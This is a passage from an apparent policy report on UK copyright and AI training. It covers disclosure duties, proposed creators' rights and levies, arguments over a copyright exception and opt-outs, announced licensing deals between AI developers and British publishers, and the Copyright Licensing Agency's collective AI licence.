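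Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition said that startups could not possibly meet a demand for such detail. Her organisation told the UK government that automated reports would contain errors, so staff would have to check them by hand. The trade body techUK also expected high costs, but acknowledged that a minority of its members thought well-designed rules need not be disproportionately expensive. The committee's answer was lighter duties for smaller firms. That would protect startups but leave right holders with a gap in disclosure, because the firms whose fine-tuning falls under UK law are often small.

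Technology companies questioned whether right holders would benefit. techUK warned that very long disclosures could make it harder for smaller right holders to check for their works. A photographer could not read a list of billions of images, but a collecting society with suitable software might search it on behalf of thousands of members. Ali asked what the point of detailed disclosure would be if it could not lead to payment for each work. Disclosure would still be useful to right holders who want to refuse permission or find out whether a developer ignored their opt-out.

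Meta warned that developers would build and release fewer models in countries with burdensome rules. Guy Gadney, who runs the creative technology company Charismatic.ai, told the committee that a British business can lose its competitive position if it gets a new model even two weeks late. Newton-Rex was "perfectly fine" with deterring companies that had taken creators' work. The EU's rules require much less disclosure than British right holders want, so they are a poor guide to how companies would respond to a duty to list individual works.

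### Early results abroad

When the UK government reported in March 2026, the EU and Californian disclosure rules had produced little evidence about licensing. The EU had required summaries of training data for seven months and California for less than three, and the government described the effectiveness of the EU's approach as "still unknown". The European Commission could not fine companies for poor summaries until August 2026, when the maximum penalty would be 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told the Lords committee that the EU was "really struggling" to put the rules into practice, although he thought a summary could be a good approach. CREATe also called the EU template promising, but said regulators and industry still had to settle how much detail it should require.

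A rise in licensing since August 2025 would not by itself show that disclosure caused it. CREATe had recorded 120 agreements worldwide by December 2025, and developers signed many of them before the EU rules applied. They wanted to reduce legal risk, but also to get good data and material for AI search. Better evidence would be right holders finding their works through a published summary and then obtaining a licence, or developers starting to pay for material on the open web once they had to name their sources.

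### Proposals that go beyond disclosure

Disclosure helps the owner of the rights in a work, who may not be its creator. Film directors and actors, for example, often have to assign their exclusive rights to the producer. If disclosure persuaded a developer to license a film, the producer would receive the fee, and the director's share would depend on a contract that may not cover AI. Creators' groups worry that little of the licensing money would reach their members, and some want new rights that do not depend on those contracts.

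The Council of Music Makers, an alliance of organisations for songwriters, performers and other music creators, proposed an "exclusive right to synthesise" a work or performance with AI. Creators could use this right to forbid AI uses as well as charge for them. Unless the law prevented it, a label might ask musicians to sign the new right over, as labels do with other rights. The council therefore also demanded that developers obtain consent from the original creators. Its response to the UK government said this consent must be "explicit, specific and meaningful", and that nobody should infer it from general wording in old contracts.

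Record labels and the main music licensing bodies wanted less intervention. The BPI, which represents the UK recorded music industry, said that direct licensing was "emphatically the best way to create value" from recordings and that collective licences earned only a fraction of the rates. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, saw no legislative role for government in collective licensing. UK Music and PPL, which collects royalties for performers and record companies, also preferred voluntary deals. They were all commenting on licensing in general, not on the synthesis right. But a label that needed a new signature from every musician on a recording would find it harder to license its catalogue, and any of those musicians could refuse.

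Authors have a similar disagreement with publishers. The Society of Authors told the committee that AI training is a new right, which belongs to authors unless they have expressly granted it. It said a publisher that arranges a licence should therefore receive something like an agent's commission and should obtain the author's informed consent. The society also reported that some authors had been included in AI deals without being told who had used their works or how.

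Directors UK and the British Equity Collecting Society, which collect payments for directors and performers, proposed a right to equitable remuneration that creators could not waive. AI developers would pay collecting societies, which would pass the money to directors and performers even if they had assigned their other rights to a producer. The Lords committee recommended that the government explore this idea, while most of the music industry's licensing bodies wanted to leave payment to negotiation. Producers and labels also have a financial reason to be cautious, because a developer that has to pay creators separately may offer less for the main licence.

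A levy would avoid the need to prove which works a developer had used. Martin Senftleben, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, has proposed charging commercial providers of generative AI on what their systems produce, because that output competes with human work. A charge on services sold in the UK could apply regardless of where the provider had trained its model. It could also fund compensation for works that developers have already used, which 92% of members surveyed by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society wanted. The committee thought that under the present law the courts might be the only way to recover damages for past training.

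Under a levy, creators could lose control over their works in return for payment. A research centre at Bournemouth University suggested that the UK government combine a levy with a broad copyright exception, so developers would pay but would not need permission. Publishers and labels that want to refuse a developer, or sell it exclusive access, would lose much of their bargaining power. A levy also needs a rate and a way to divide the money, and both are difficult to set without some information about whose works developers used. The government said that the UK had no precedent for a statutory copyright levy, and that a payment everyone considered fair would probably be hard to find.

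## The case for a copyright exception

Several of the largest AI developers want British law to let them train on the open web without asking copyright owners or paying them. They accept some licensing. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) points out that developers pay for archives and spare film footage even in countries with broad exceptions, because they cannot get that material any other way. But the developers argue that licences cannot supply the billions of works they use in pre-training.

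Supporters of an exception also see training as different from the uses that copyright is meant to control. Google (2025) called it a "non-expressive use", meaning roughly that software analyses a work for patterns and nobody reads or watches it. Anthropic told the UK government that a broad exception was "consistent with copyright's purpose and function". The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, said that anyone who has lawfully acquired a work should be as free to analyse it by machine as by reading it. This reasoning is persuasive for a system that screens for breast cancer, but less so for a model whose songs compete with those it was trained on, which is what many creators object to.

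OpenAI suggested three conditions for a broad exception. Developers would have to obtain their copies lawfully, use them only for data mining without passing them on, and take reasonable steps to prevent infringing output. The first condition would exclude pirated books. In the version that officials assessed, copyright owners could still charge for subscriptions and sue if a model reproduced their work.

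### The cost of reaching every owner

A developer may need works from millions of owners, many of whom it cannot identify. Each work also has only a small influence on a model trained on billions of them. The cost of finding an owner and agreeing terms, which economists call a transaction cost, can therefore exceed the work's value to the developer.

Suppose a developer wants a billion web pages from 20 million owners, who each own 50. Each page adds 1p to the value of the model, and finding an owner and agreeing a licence costs £20. These figures are hypothetical, as are those in the table. The developer would spend £400 million on finding owners and agreeing licences for pages worth £10 million to it, before paying any of the owners.

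| Hypothetical licence | Pages | Value to the developer | Cost of the deal | Most it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small owner | 50 | 50p | £20 | Nothing |
| One large publisher | 5 million | £50,000 | £10,000 | £40,000 |
| A collecting society for 100,000 small owners | 5 million | £50,000 | £10,000 | £40,000, or 40p per owner |

The publisher gets an offer because a single negotiation covers five million pages, but the small owner gets none, even if she would accept a penny. A collecting society could obtain the same price for small owners, but each would receive at most 40p, less the society's costs. Transaction costs are therefore a strong argument against negotiating with every owner separately, but a weaker one against collective licences. OpenAI also opposed collective licences, telling the government that compulsory licensing would slow AI development in the UK and limit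 access to training data.

The penny in this example is how much less the model would be worth if one page were missing. If all the pages were missing, there would be no model, so together they may be worth far more than £10 million. A developer negotiating with one owner can reasonably offer almost nothing, while owners who negotiate together can ask for much more. The small value of each work explains why individual deals fail, but it does not show that owners as a group should receive nothing.

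Developers currently spend little on data. Officials put worldwide revenue from AI training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI in 2024. The Publishers Association cited a report that developers spend 0.1% of their budgets on licensing. Both figures are low partly because developers take so much material without paying, so neither measures what it would cost to license everything. Officials thought that licensing everything could raise prices for users.

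Right holders reply that licensing already works. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the UK government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions. Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI are a more useful example, because the site used to let crawlers collect its users' posts and now requires authorisation. Developers will evidently pay for online material if its owner can restrict access and they cannot find an equivalent elsewhere, but that is still far from licensing a large part of the web.

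An exception would weaken the position of copyright owners who hope to license their work. Right holders said they would be "competing with free", and UK Music expected its industry to lose millions of pounds in potential licensing revenue. Officials agreed that, of all the options, a broad exception posed the greatest risk to licensing income. They also expected most of the income lost by British creative firms to benefit developers outside the UK.

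More copyright owners might also put their work behind paywalls or block crawlers, which would leave less material openly available. Officials cited a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang, in which lenient copyright improves AI without discouraging creators as long as existing works are plentiful. Once data becomes scarce, lenient copyright leads people to create less, which holds back AI as well. On that reasoning, an exception would do the most harm where developers need a steady supply of new work, such as news.

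### Where companies train

Supporters of an exception say that refusing one will not keep British works out of AI models. The Startup Coalition told the UK government that developers would train on UK data whether or not right holders had opted out, and that the country would miss the economic benefit. OpenAI said that American copyright exceptions had made it possible to invest in the United States, where it had announced Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project. Responding to the House of Lords committee a week before the government's report, the trade body techUK (2026) argued that training creates sustained demand for computing power, and that the UK may struggle to build data centres or models of its own if training happens elsewhere.

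Supporters of an exception also point to the law in competing countries. OpenUK (2025), which promotes open technology, preferred the broad exception and warned that Britain could fall behind the United States and Singapore. techUK made a similar comparison that included Japan and the EU, and described their rules as clearer than Britain's. This overstated their clarity. When the government reported, American courts had not settled how far fair use covers training. Japanese guidance excludes RAG, datasets sold for analysis and works that their owners have restricted by technical means. Singapore's law is closest to what many developers want. It covers commercial use and can protect someone who unknowingly copies from an infringing source.

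Some supporters estimate that an exception would bring large economic benefits. Walker and Verseckaite (2025), in the techUK article *AI, creativity, and copyright*, cited estimates by the policy group UK Day One that a broad exception would bring benefits of about £22 billion over five years and £132 billion over twenty. The group also estimated that a licensing-only approach would cost the economy at least £30 billion over five years and £182 billion over twenty. These estimates depend heavily on how much AI activity copyright is holding back.

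Critics say this weakness is common in such modelling. *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026), by the Australian collecting society Copyright Agency, describes a review of three reports by supporters of an exception. The reviewers said the modelling wrongly treated copyright as the main constraint on AI growth, ahead of skills, computing capacity, energy and land, and left out the effect on the creative industries. The society has an interest in the outcome, but British officials had similar doubts about how much copyright mattered.

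The UK government also cited American research linking fair use to 5.25% higher R&D spending by technology and hardware firms. Few countries besides the United States have fair use, so the difference could have many other causes. OpenAI noted that the creative industries had continued to grow in the United States and Japan, but they might have grown faster if developers had paid for more of their work.

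The government thought a broad exception was the option most likely to bring foundation model training to Britain, though not enough on its own. It was more doubtful about the opt-out exception, which it said "may not be decisive in many AI firms' choice of training location". Companies already training abroad might see little reason to move. American rulings against unlicensed training would make a British exception more attractive to them, but also more costly to right holders.

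In its evidence, OpenAI listed energy costs and the planning system among the things that would have to be competitive. It chose the UK for its first international office, in 2023, under the existing copyright law, partly to recruit British researchers. But it said that its research staff there was still small and that uncompetitive rules would make it harder to expand.

The firms most likely to use a British exception are small ones that cannot easily train abroad. Officials also mentioned universities, healthcare organisations and scientific companies that develop models in the UK. In the survey that Microsoft commissioned, 19% of UK firms said they did some form of data mining, and 74% of those said access to external data was essential. These users are a better reason for an exception than the hope of attracting frontier developers. But many of them may only need to analyse material,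 which a narrower exception could allow.

### The dispute over opt-outs

Supporters of an exception disagree about whether right holders should be able to opt out. Google considered the broad exception the most competitive option but accepted an opt-out to give right holders "choice and control". It also wanted a separate exception for commercial research. Keller (2025) called the EU's approach a "sensible balance" in the Open Future Foundation's *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. Walker and Verseckaite also preferred a broad exception but would accept an opt-out as a compromise. They wanted developers to be able to detect opt-outs automatically when collecting data, and they wanted the law to define a reasonable effort to do so.

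OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition wanted the broad exception, as did EARE (2025), a coalition of research and innovation organisations. OpenAI feared that if owners could opt out easily and collectively, most copyright material would become unavailable, leaving developers in much the same position as under existing law but with added transparency duties. It also feared that only companies with a great deal of money or data could then train advanced models. Knowledge Rights 21, which represents research and innovation interests, objected that users would have to "relicense access to content they already have lawful access to". For example, a university that had paid for a journal could need further permission to mine it.

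The Creators' Rights Alliance told the UK government that individuals with large numbers of works would find it impossible to opt them all out of AI training. Sony Music argued that without a working opt-out, the government's preferred option would be no different from a broad exception. The British Copyright Council's *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* called the proposal "ineffective, unworkable and damaging".

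Both predictions could be right about different copyright owners. The UK government cited an estimate that 79% of leading news sites already use some protection against AI scraping, although only a minority of all websites are fully protected. Newspapers would probably opt out, and developers would then lose some of the most valuable material. Many illustrators would not know how to opt out, so the creators with the fewest resources would lose control of their work.

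Much of the argument is about what an opt-out should cover. Google said that robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages of a website, was already an effective mechanism. It works only if crawlers comply, and it does not cover a photograph that somebody has reposted on another site. OpenAI acknowledged that robots.txt could not distinguish well between individual files. Owners can attach instructions to an individual file, but social media platforms sometimes remove them. Blocking a crawler can also remove a site from search results if the same crawler serves a search engine.

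Right holders want an opt-out to apply to a work wherever a copy appears, while developers want to check for opt-outs only when they collect the data. OpenAI said that checking for new opt-outs before each training run would create "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining", and that it could not remove what a finished model had learned. The system that developers find practical would help photographers and illustrators least, because their pictures often circulate on sites they do not control. A central register might help them, but someone would have to match each copy to its entry and decide what happens when co-authors disagree.

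### Narrower exceptions

Exceptions for particular uses were the most popular alternative respondents suggested. The government's March 2026 report outlined one for research and another for the public interest, but did not define the exact scope of either.

The research exception would allow people to copy works to develop or use a model as an analytical tool. For instance, a laboratory could fine-tune a model on lawfully obtained papers to look for new medicines, but a company could not use the exception to train a music generator on songs. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance told the UK government that the existing exception for non-commercial research should cover research more broadly, including partnerships between public and private bodies.

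The public-interest exception might cover online safety and national security. A tool that identifies harmful content has to analyse all the relevant material, including works whose owners would refuse permission. Some public bodies had told the government they were worried about infringing copyright when using AI for such tasks.

Under either exception, users would need lawful access to the works. The government suggested ruling out pirated copies and letting owners control access through contracts, subscriptions and technical tools. These safeguards would protect publishers, but some researchers feared that a cautious interpretation of "lawful access" would keep them from material they needed.

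Officials expected a narrow exception to reduce licensing income less than broader ones would. They thought it would mainly help small British firms and individuals, because it would not cover the training of general-purpose models. But they wanted a clearer definition and more evidence before assessing it properly, so the government neither adopted nor rejected the research and public-interest exceptions. On a broad exception with compulsory payment, it noted that many right holders and developers preferred exclusive licences.

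The hardest part of an exception would be separating analysis from generation. The same model can summarise a scientific paper and write a song, so a rule based on purpose would have to cover what people do with a model after training. CREATe proposed drawing the line at market entry. Developers would have more freedom during research, but before selling a product they would need licences and have to disclose their training material. That would help universities and startups test ideas, though they might discover only later that they could not afford the licences.

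The trade body techUK published *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026) the day after the government's report. It complained that ministers had "effectively parked" the discussion of data mining. It offered to work with the government and the creative industries on a compromise, but said failing to at least match competitors' rules would hold back the development and use of AI in Britain. A research exception would not meet that standard, because the EU's opt-out exception also covers commercial data mining.

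## Direct deals between AI developers and large right holders

Companies have announced more deals since the government decided to leave licensing to the market, and several of the largest technology firms now pay British publishers. It is much less clear whether anyone pays to train on web pages that a crawler can already read, the use that right holders and developers disagree about most.

### The count of announced deals

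*The AI licensing economy*, a short analysis that CREATe published on 24 February 2025, covers known commercial agreements between content providers and AI developers. The UK government reported the paper's results for deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025. News publishing accounted for 68% of the deals, images for 14% and academic publishing for 7%, leaving 11% for all other sectors, including music, film and trade books.

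OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity appeared most often as buyers. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta appeared less often, possibly because they could mine data from their own platforms.

The research identified about 14 deals from 2024 in which the content provider's parent company was based in the UK. All were in news or academic publishing. The UK government added in its impact assessment that the buyers were only four AI companies, all American, and that the deals brought money into the British economy.

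The figure of 14 leaves out some important British material because it covers only companies with a UK-based parent. The Times and The Sun belong to News Corp, an American company, and the Financial Times has a Japanese owner. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI has the highest price of any news deal officials cited.

A count of announcements also gives a £4 million deal the same weight as a £40 million one, and it does not fall when a contract ends. It misses agreements that nobody announces. Reuters, for instance, had said by October 2024 that it had deals with AI companies it did not name. News may be over-represented because news companies report on their own industry, while an academic publisher has less reason to publicise a sale.

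The biggest unknown is how much material developers used without any agreement. Fourteen deals would be a lot if they trained on the work of 20 British publishers but very few if they trained on the work of 20,000, and only the developers know which figure is closer to the truth.

By October 2024, the Tow Center at Columbia University had counted at least 26 international publishers with deals struck that year, according to the Reuters Institute's *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers* (2024). A growth rate cannot be calculated from this figure and CREATe's later total of 120, because the Tow Center counted publishers, while CREATe counted agreements in every sector.

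### British news publishers

Reach, which owns the Mirror, the Express and many regional newspapers, signed two of the main British deals of 2026. In March it licensed its content for use in Amazon's Nova AI model and Alexa assistant. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that Amazon pays according to use. In October Reach agreed to give Google "enhanced content rights" and to test experimental AI features. *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that the companies did not disclose the price, the length of the agreement or the features they would test.

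Google has offered confidential agreements to most major British news publishers. Ponsford (2026) reports in *The prisoner's dilemma* that these last two years and cover AI training, grounding (basing answers on retrieved documents) and AI Mode, Google's conversational search service. The Guardian and the Financial Times have signed, and each reportedly earns single-figure millions a year from its deal.

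The table lists the main announced deals with British publishers, and with News Corp because of its British titles. It includes one academic publisher, Taylor & Francis.

| Parties | Date | What the deal covers | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | News content | About £40 million a year (estimate) | UK government |
| Taylor & Francis and an AI company | 2024 | Academic content | At least $10 million (estimate) | UK government |
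| DMG Media and ProRata | November 2024 | Content, including archives | Not disclosed; DMG also invested in ProRata | Tobitt |
| Future and OpenAI | December 2024 | Content shown to OpenAI's users | "Not financially material" to Future | Tobitt |
| The Independent and Perplexity | December 2024 | Content cited in AI answers | A share of advertising revenue | Tobitt |
| The Guardian and OpenAI | February 2025 | Summaries and extracts in ChatGPT | Not disclosed | Tobitt |
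| The Guardian and Google | December 2025 | Display and delivery of content; reportedly also AI training | Single-figure millions a year | Ponsford |
| Financial Times and Google | February 2026 | As for The Guardian | Single-figure millions a year | Ponsford |
| Reach and Amazon | March 2026 | Content for Nova and Alexa | Depends on use | Tobitt |
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Archives of US and UK titles, and new reporting | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Tobitt |
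| Reach and Google | October 2026 | "Enhanced content rights" | Not disclosed | Abu-Fadel |

Officials put smaller news deals at around £4 million a year, a tenth of their estimate for News Corp. But News Corp owns The Wall Street Journal as well as its British titles, and neither of the company's reported prices shows how much the buyer is paying for the British ones. For comparison, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon pays The New York Times $20–25 million a year.

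Madhav Chinnappa, who spent 13 years helping to manage Google's partnerships with publishers, said in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Britain does not fit that pattern well, because OpenAI has signed The Guardian, the Financial Times, Future and News Corp, although all four are large publishers. Anthropic had signed no licensing deals by August 2026, according to Ponsford.

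### Academic publishing, books, images, music and film

Academic publishers have a longer history of selling this kind of permission. Besides the Taylor & Francis deal, the government cited several by the American publisher Wiley, reportedly worth $21–23 million. Oxford University Press and Sage also have existing or planned deals, according to a tracker run by the research organisation Ithaka S+R and described in Boston College Law Library's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI*. *Content Superpower*, a report summarised by Knowledgespeak, forecasts that all the major British academic publishers will be in the AI licensing market by the end of 2026, though that could mean anything from one small agreement to a large part of a publisher's income.

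The Publishers Association said British academic publishers received £335 million from commercial text and data mining licences in 2021, more than eight times the annual value of News Corp's deal with OpenAI. Most of the announced AI deals date from 2023 onwards, so this money must have come from something else. Officials thought it could have come from many smaller purchases by commercial research organisations. A drug company, for example, might pay to search thousands of papers for links between a gene and a disease.

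The £335 million is therefore evidence that companies will pay to analyse specialist material when they need a licence. These customers had fewer alternatives than a developer that trains abroad on open web pages, because they could not rely on the UK's text and data mining exception and many journals are behind paywalls. The Publishers Association expected text and data mining revenue to have grown substantially by 2025, but some of that growth could come from the same research customers.

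Few deals are on record for trade books (books for general readers). HarperCollins, owned by News Corp, reportedly asked its authors to consent to a training licence. None of the 14 deals in 2024 was in trade publishing.

The main image deals in Press Gazette's list are also between foreign right holders and AI companies, although one buyer is British. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video avatars, took a research licence to Shutterstock's video library in April 2025, which the two companies could later extend into a commercial licence. Synthesia was unusually clear about training, saying it was using the videos to test ways of pre-training a new model. Getty Images' agreement with Perplexity, announced in October 2025, covers the display of pictures in search results, with credits and links.

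The music companies Universal, Warner and Sony hold many of the most valuable recordings by British artists. All three have licensed the start-up Klay to train its models, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). Universal and Warner have also signed with Udio, and the independent labels' body Merlin has made its own agreements. These deals are better evidence of a market for training licences than most news deals are. But they are with specialist music services, which need the labels' cooperation more than developers of general-purpose models do.

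The best-known film deal is between two American companies. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let users of OpenAI's video app Sora put more than 200 Disney characters in their videos, which is different from allowing OpenAI to train on its films. Disney also announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, so the deal does not provide a useful price for either use. The government cited no British equivalent in film or television, though it noted that the BBC was taking action to prevent unauthorised scraping.

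### What the developers are buying

A right holder that grants a training licence cannot easily withdraw what the model has learned, so it has to secure its payment in advance or charge for each new model. A retrieval licence covers the documents that a system fetches for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The publisher can stop supplying articles when the contract ends, and the developer can record how often the system uses each article. Payment by use is therefore practical for retrieval but difficult for training.

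Developers also pay for access to material they could not otherwise obtain, such as an archive behind a paywall, or for a convenient way to receive it. Many contracts provide an API, a connection that delivers articles directly to the developer's software. One agreement may cover training, retrieval and access, and companies often announce it as a "partnership" without saying how much the developer is paying for each.

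Some foreign deals are clearer about whether training is allowed. The New York Times allows Amazon to train its models on articles and to display summaries. Le Monde lets Perplexity use its journalism in answers but not for training. The British announcements are mostly about display. OpenAI (2025) said its users would receive extended summaries of The Guardian's reporting, with attribution and links. Reach's chief executive told staff that the company's content "supports" Amazon's Nova model and is a source for Alexa's answers. The Alexa use is retrieval, but "supports" could mean training, retrieval or both.

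The government thought some access deals might also cover public pages, which would give developers legal certainty about using them. A blogger writing as posth argues that most publicly reported agreements are not licences "in the strict legal sense". That is too sweeping for contracts such as Amazon's with The New York Times, but a deal described as a "partnership" may not be a licence.

Google's Roxanne Carter told British parliamentarians that the company would pay for controlled access to archives, datasets and APIs, although it rejects the need for a licence to train on the open web. According to Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines*, Google accepts that copyright may apply to an AI answer that names or links to a source, but not to one without any brand, link or attribution. One media executive objected that Google benefits from the journalism either way. Under this distinction,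 a company could reduce what it owes by leaving out the attribution.

Developers buy access even in countries with broad copyright exceptions, so growth in these deals is weak evidence that copyright law is making them pay. Payments for training on openly available pages would be much better evidence, and Google's confidential contracts may include such payments.

*Google announces AI deals with publishers* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Google's first AI deals, in December 2025, paid for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs" and did not mention licensing. By August 2026, Press Gazette understood that the contracts on offer in Britain also allowed training. If so, Google is asking publishers for permission it says it does not need. It may want certainty in case the courts disagree, or it may place little value on training and be paying for the other rights in the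 contract.

### Lawsuits and promises not to sue

Warner settled its copyright case against Udio in November 2025 and licensed a new AI music service at the same time (Copyhype, 2025). Universal also reached its agreement after a legal dispute. The payment in such a deal may include compensation for past copying and the cost of avoiding a trial, so even a published price would not show what a new customer should pay. Similarly, the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement.

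Klay appears to have obtained its licences without being sued. But the labels had already taken legal action against competing music services, which must have given Klay a reason to negotiate. News publishers also combine lawsuits with licences. Digiday notes that News Corp sued Perplexity in October 2024, the same year it signed with OpenAI. Reach was considering a case against OpenAI when it announced its deal with Amazon.

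Google's contracts reportedly include a promise by the publisher not to sue. One source with close knowledge of the company told Ponsford that they were "no-sue deals" and that Google was "renting peace". Google says it pays for enhanced content rights and specialised delivery, and to make experimental AI features possible. The source was anonymous and the contracts are secret, so it is hard to tell which account is right. Both could be true, since a publisher can license its articles and promise not to sue in the same contract.

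How long licensing payments last depends partly on why developers make them. A developer that wants an archive will probably keep paying while the archive is useful, but one that pays to avoid a lawsuit has less reason to continue if courts decide that training is lawful. Getty dropped its training claim during its British trial against Stability AI, so the case gave developers no new reason to fear such claims in Britain.

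Competition law has also affected these negotiations. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled that Google must let publishers keep their content out of certain AI uses, such as fine-tuning its models. Fortune (2026) reports that the CMA expected this to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations over content. But publishers that sign Google's new deals cannot opt out of AI indexing, according to Tobitt (2026).

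Ponsford suggests that the contracts could make the ruling largely irrelevant. The ruling may instead have helped publishers get paid, since Google has more reason to pay for permission that they can refuse. It cannot explain why Google began paying, because the first deals came six months earlier. If the ruling did help, later contracts should be worth more than the early ones, but the prices are secret.

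### How much the market has grown

The clearest change since the CREATe study is that Amazon, Meta and Google have signed with several British publishers, or with companies that own British titles. OpenAI and Perplexity had signed the most deals up to February 2025, and publishers are better off with five buyers than with two. Google's AI programme started with a small group of publishers in December 2025 and had more than 200 publications worldwide by August 2026.

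The number of right holders with deals has grown more slowly than the number of deals, because some publishers have signed several. The Guardian has agreements with OpenAI, ProRata and Google, while News Corp and Reach have at least two each. Counting announcements therefore exaggerates how far licensing has spread.

Prices show little sign of rising. News Corp's deal with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year, close to what it reportedly gets from OpenAI under a contract signed two years earlier. The comparison is rough because the two agreements may cover different rights, but the published figures allow few others.

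Some of Google's AI money may also replace earlier payments. Since 2020 Google has paid publishers to appear in News Showcase, which is worth more than £1 million a year to British national newspapers and the bigger regional groups. Jason Kint, who runs the American trade body Digital Content Next, said Google was offering the new contracts to all its British Showcase partners. He suggested that a publisher that refused could lose its Showcase income and have to lay off journalists. Google told Press Gazette that it continues to renew Showcase agreements. If the AI contracts replace those agreements, a newspaper that used to receive £1 million from Showcase and now receives £3 million for AI has gained £2 million.

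Publishers also have to weigh this income against the readers they lose to AI summaries. One major publisher told Ponsford that it had compared the two and planned to sign with Google. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*, publishers lost referral traffic whether or not they had AI deals. British news and magazine publishers' advertising revenue appears to have fallen by nearly £60 million in 2025, or about 5%, to £1.1 billion, based on Press Gazette's figures, though AI is probably only one of the causes. Among the known British deals, only those with News Corp come anywhere near the size of that loss.

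Some developers are also moving to payment by use. Perplexity has set aside $42.5 million for publishers, which it will divide according to how often people and its AI agent use their content, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. Microsoft is building a marketplace that pays by use. Reach's chief executive preferred Amazon's terms to a flat fee because they gave Reach more control and showed how Amazon used its articles. However, a publisher paid by use cannot predict its income and has to rely on the developer's count.

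Renewals will be a better test of demand than new announcements, because by then developers will know how much they need the content and publishers will know how much the deals have earned them. If Google's contracts last two years, those from December 2025 will end around December 2027. Some may end earlier, as one publisher told Ponsford that it could leave its agreement with Google on 90 days' notice.

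### Secret terms and separate negotiations

Because of confidentiality, outsiders cannot tell for most of the British deals whether the developer may train on the articles or keep using a model after the contract ends, or whether the publisher has given up claims over past copying. With so few published prices, the government cannot calculate the market's total value or judge whether a price is fair.

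Publishers also do not know what their competitors accepted or how developers use their work, and Brookings describes them as "negotiating blind". A developer that has signed several contracts knows much more about the going rate. According to Ponsford, Google's agreements are take-it-or-leave-it offers with non-disclosure clauses, which prevent publishers from comparing terms.

Industry sources described the result to Ponsford as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If two newspapers that cover the same story both refuse Google's offer, Google may have to improve it. If only one refuses, its rival gets the money and whatever traffic Google still sends. Both sign because neither can rely on the other to refuse.

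A publisher whose news is available elsewhere has much less bargaining power than one with the only complete archive on a subject, which can negotiate alone. Google can often replace one newspaper's report with another's. An AI answer may need only one good account of the facts, and copyright does not protect facts. Officials noted that deals often involve specialist datasets that have no easy substitute.

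SPUR, a UK-based coalition of publishers, wants to agree common standards for AI licensing deals, and The New York Times was among a group of new members in October 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Chinnappa told Ponsford that publishers should go further by blocking crawlers and selling access together through an API. He doubted that AI companies would agree to share usage data, but publishers that controlled the API could collect it themselves. He also saw no reason why a publisher could not have its own deal and take part in a collective one.

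## Collective licences

Few authors or small publishers can expect a direct deal like The Guardian's or News Corp's. The main British attempt to bring them into the market is a generative AI licence from the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), the collective management organisation for copying from books, journals and magazines. Developers say they cannot negotiate with millions of copyright owners, so CLA offers them a single contract. More than 250 publishers have opted in, but CLA and its partners have not yet named a developer that has signed.

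### How the CLA licence works

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) is a non-profit owned by four other collective management organisations. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents authors, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents publishers, and DACS and PICSEL represent visual artists. Companies, schools and public bodies pay CLA for permission to copy published material, and CLA passes the money to its members to distribute. Only ALCS and PLS have joined the AI licence, so it covers text but not pictures. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), CLA's general counsel, Serena Dederding, said PLS represents more than 4,500 publishers and ALCS about 130,000 authors.

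Publishers opt in to the scheme through PLS and choose which works to offer. They also decide whether developers may use those works for training, fine-tuning or RAG, according to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. A publisher of medical handbooks could therefore allow RAG but refuse training. Publishers do not have to be PLS members to take part, and they can still sign direct deals.

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) directs authors to the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). If a publisher opts a book in and its author objects, whether the book is included should depend on which of them holds the right to license it for AI training. Authors and publishers disagree about who holds that right, as the Society of Authors told the Lords committee.

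CLA has built an online content store with text supplied by publishers. Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, describes it as a place where AI companies can get material for training and for grounding answers in up-to-date sources. Unlike a customer with a photocopying licence, who already has the book to be copied, an AI developer needs a usable file as well as a licence. The store could appeal to companies that deny needing permission but will pay for convenient access.

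A developer that wants a licence has to contact CLA and explain what it is building. The enquiry form in CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* lists foundation models, fine-tuning, RAG, specialist models for fields such as law or medicine, and internal tools. CLA says it will tailor the permissions to each use, but gives no price. It also offers an indemnity against third-party infringement claims, which would presumably cover material from the store but not other works the developer had scraped.

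The store will exclude pictures and any works that publishers hold back, and it may lack much of the press. Some magazine publishers license copying through NLA Media Access, a separate body that also represents newspapers, and Tobitt reports that NLA was considering its own AI scheme. A developer might therefore need two collective licences for British text, plus direct deals with any large publishers that stay out of both.

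### From a licence fee to an author

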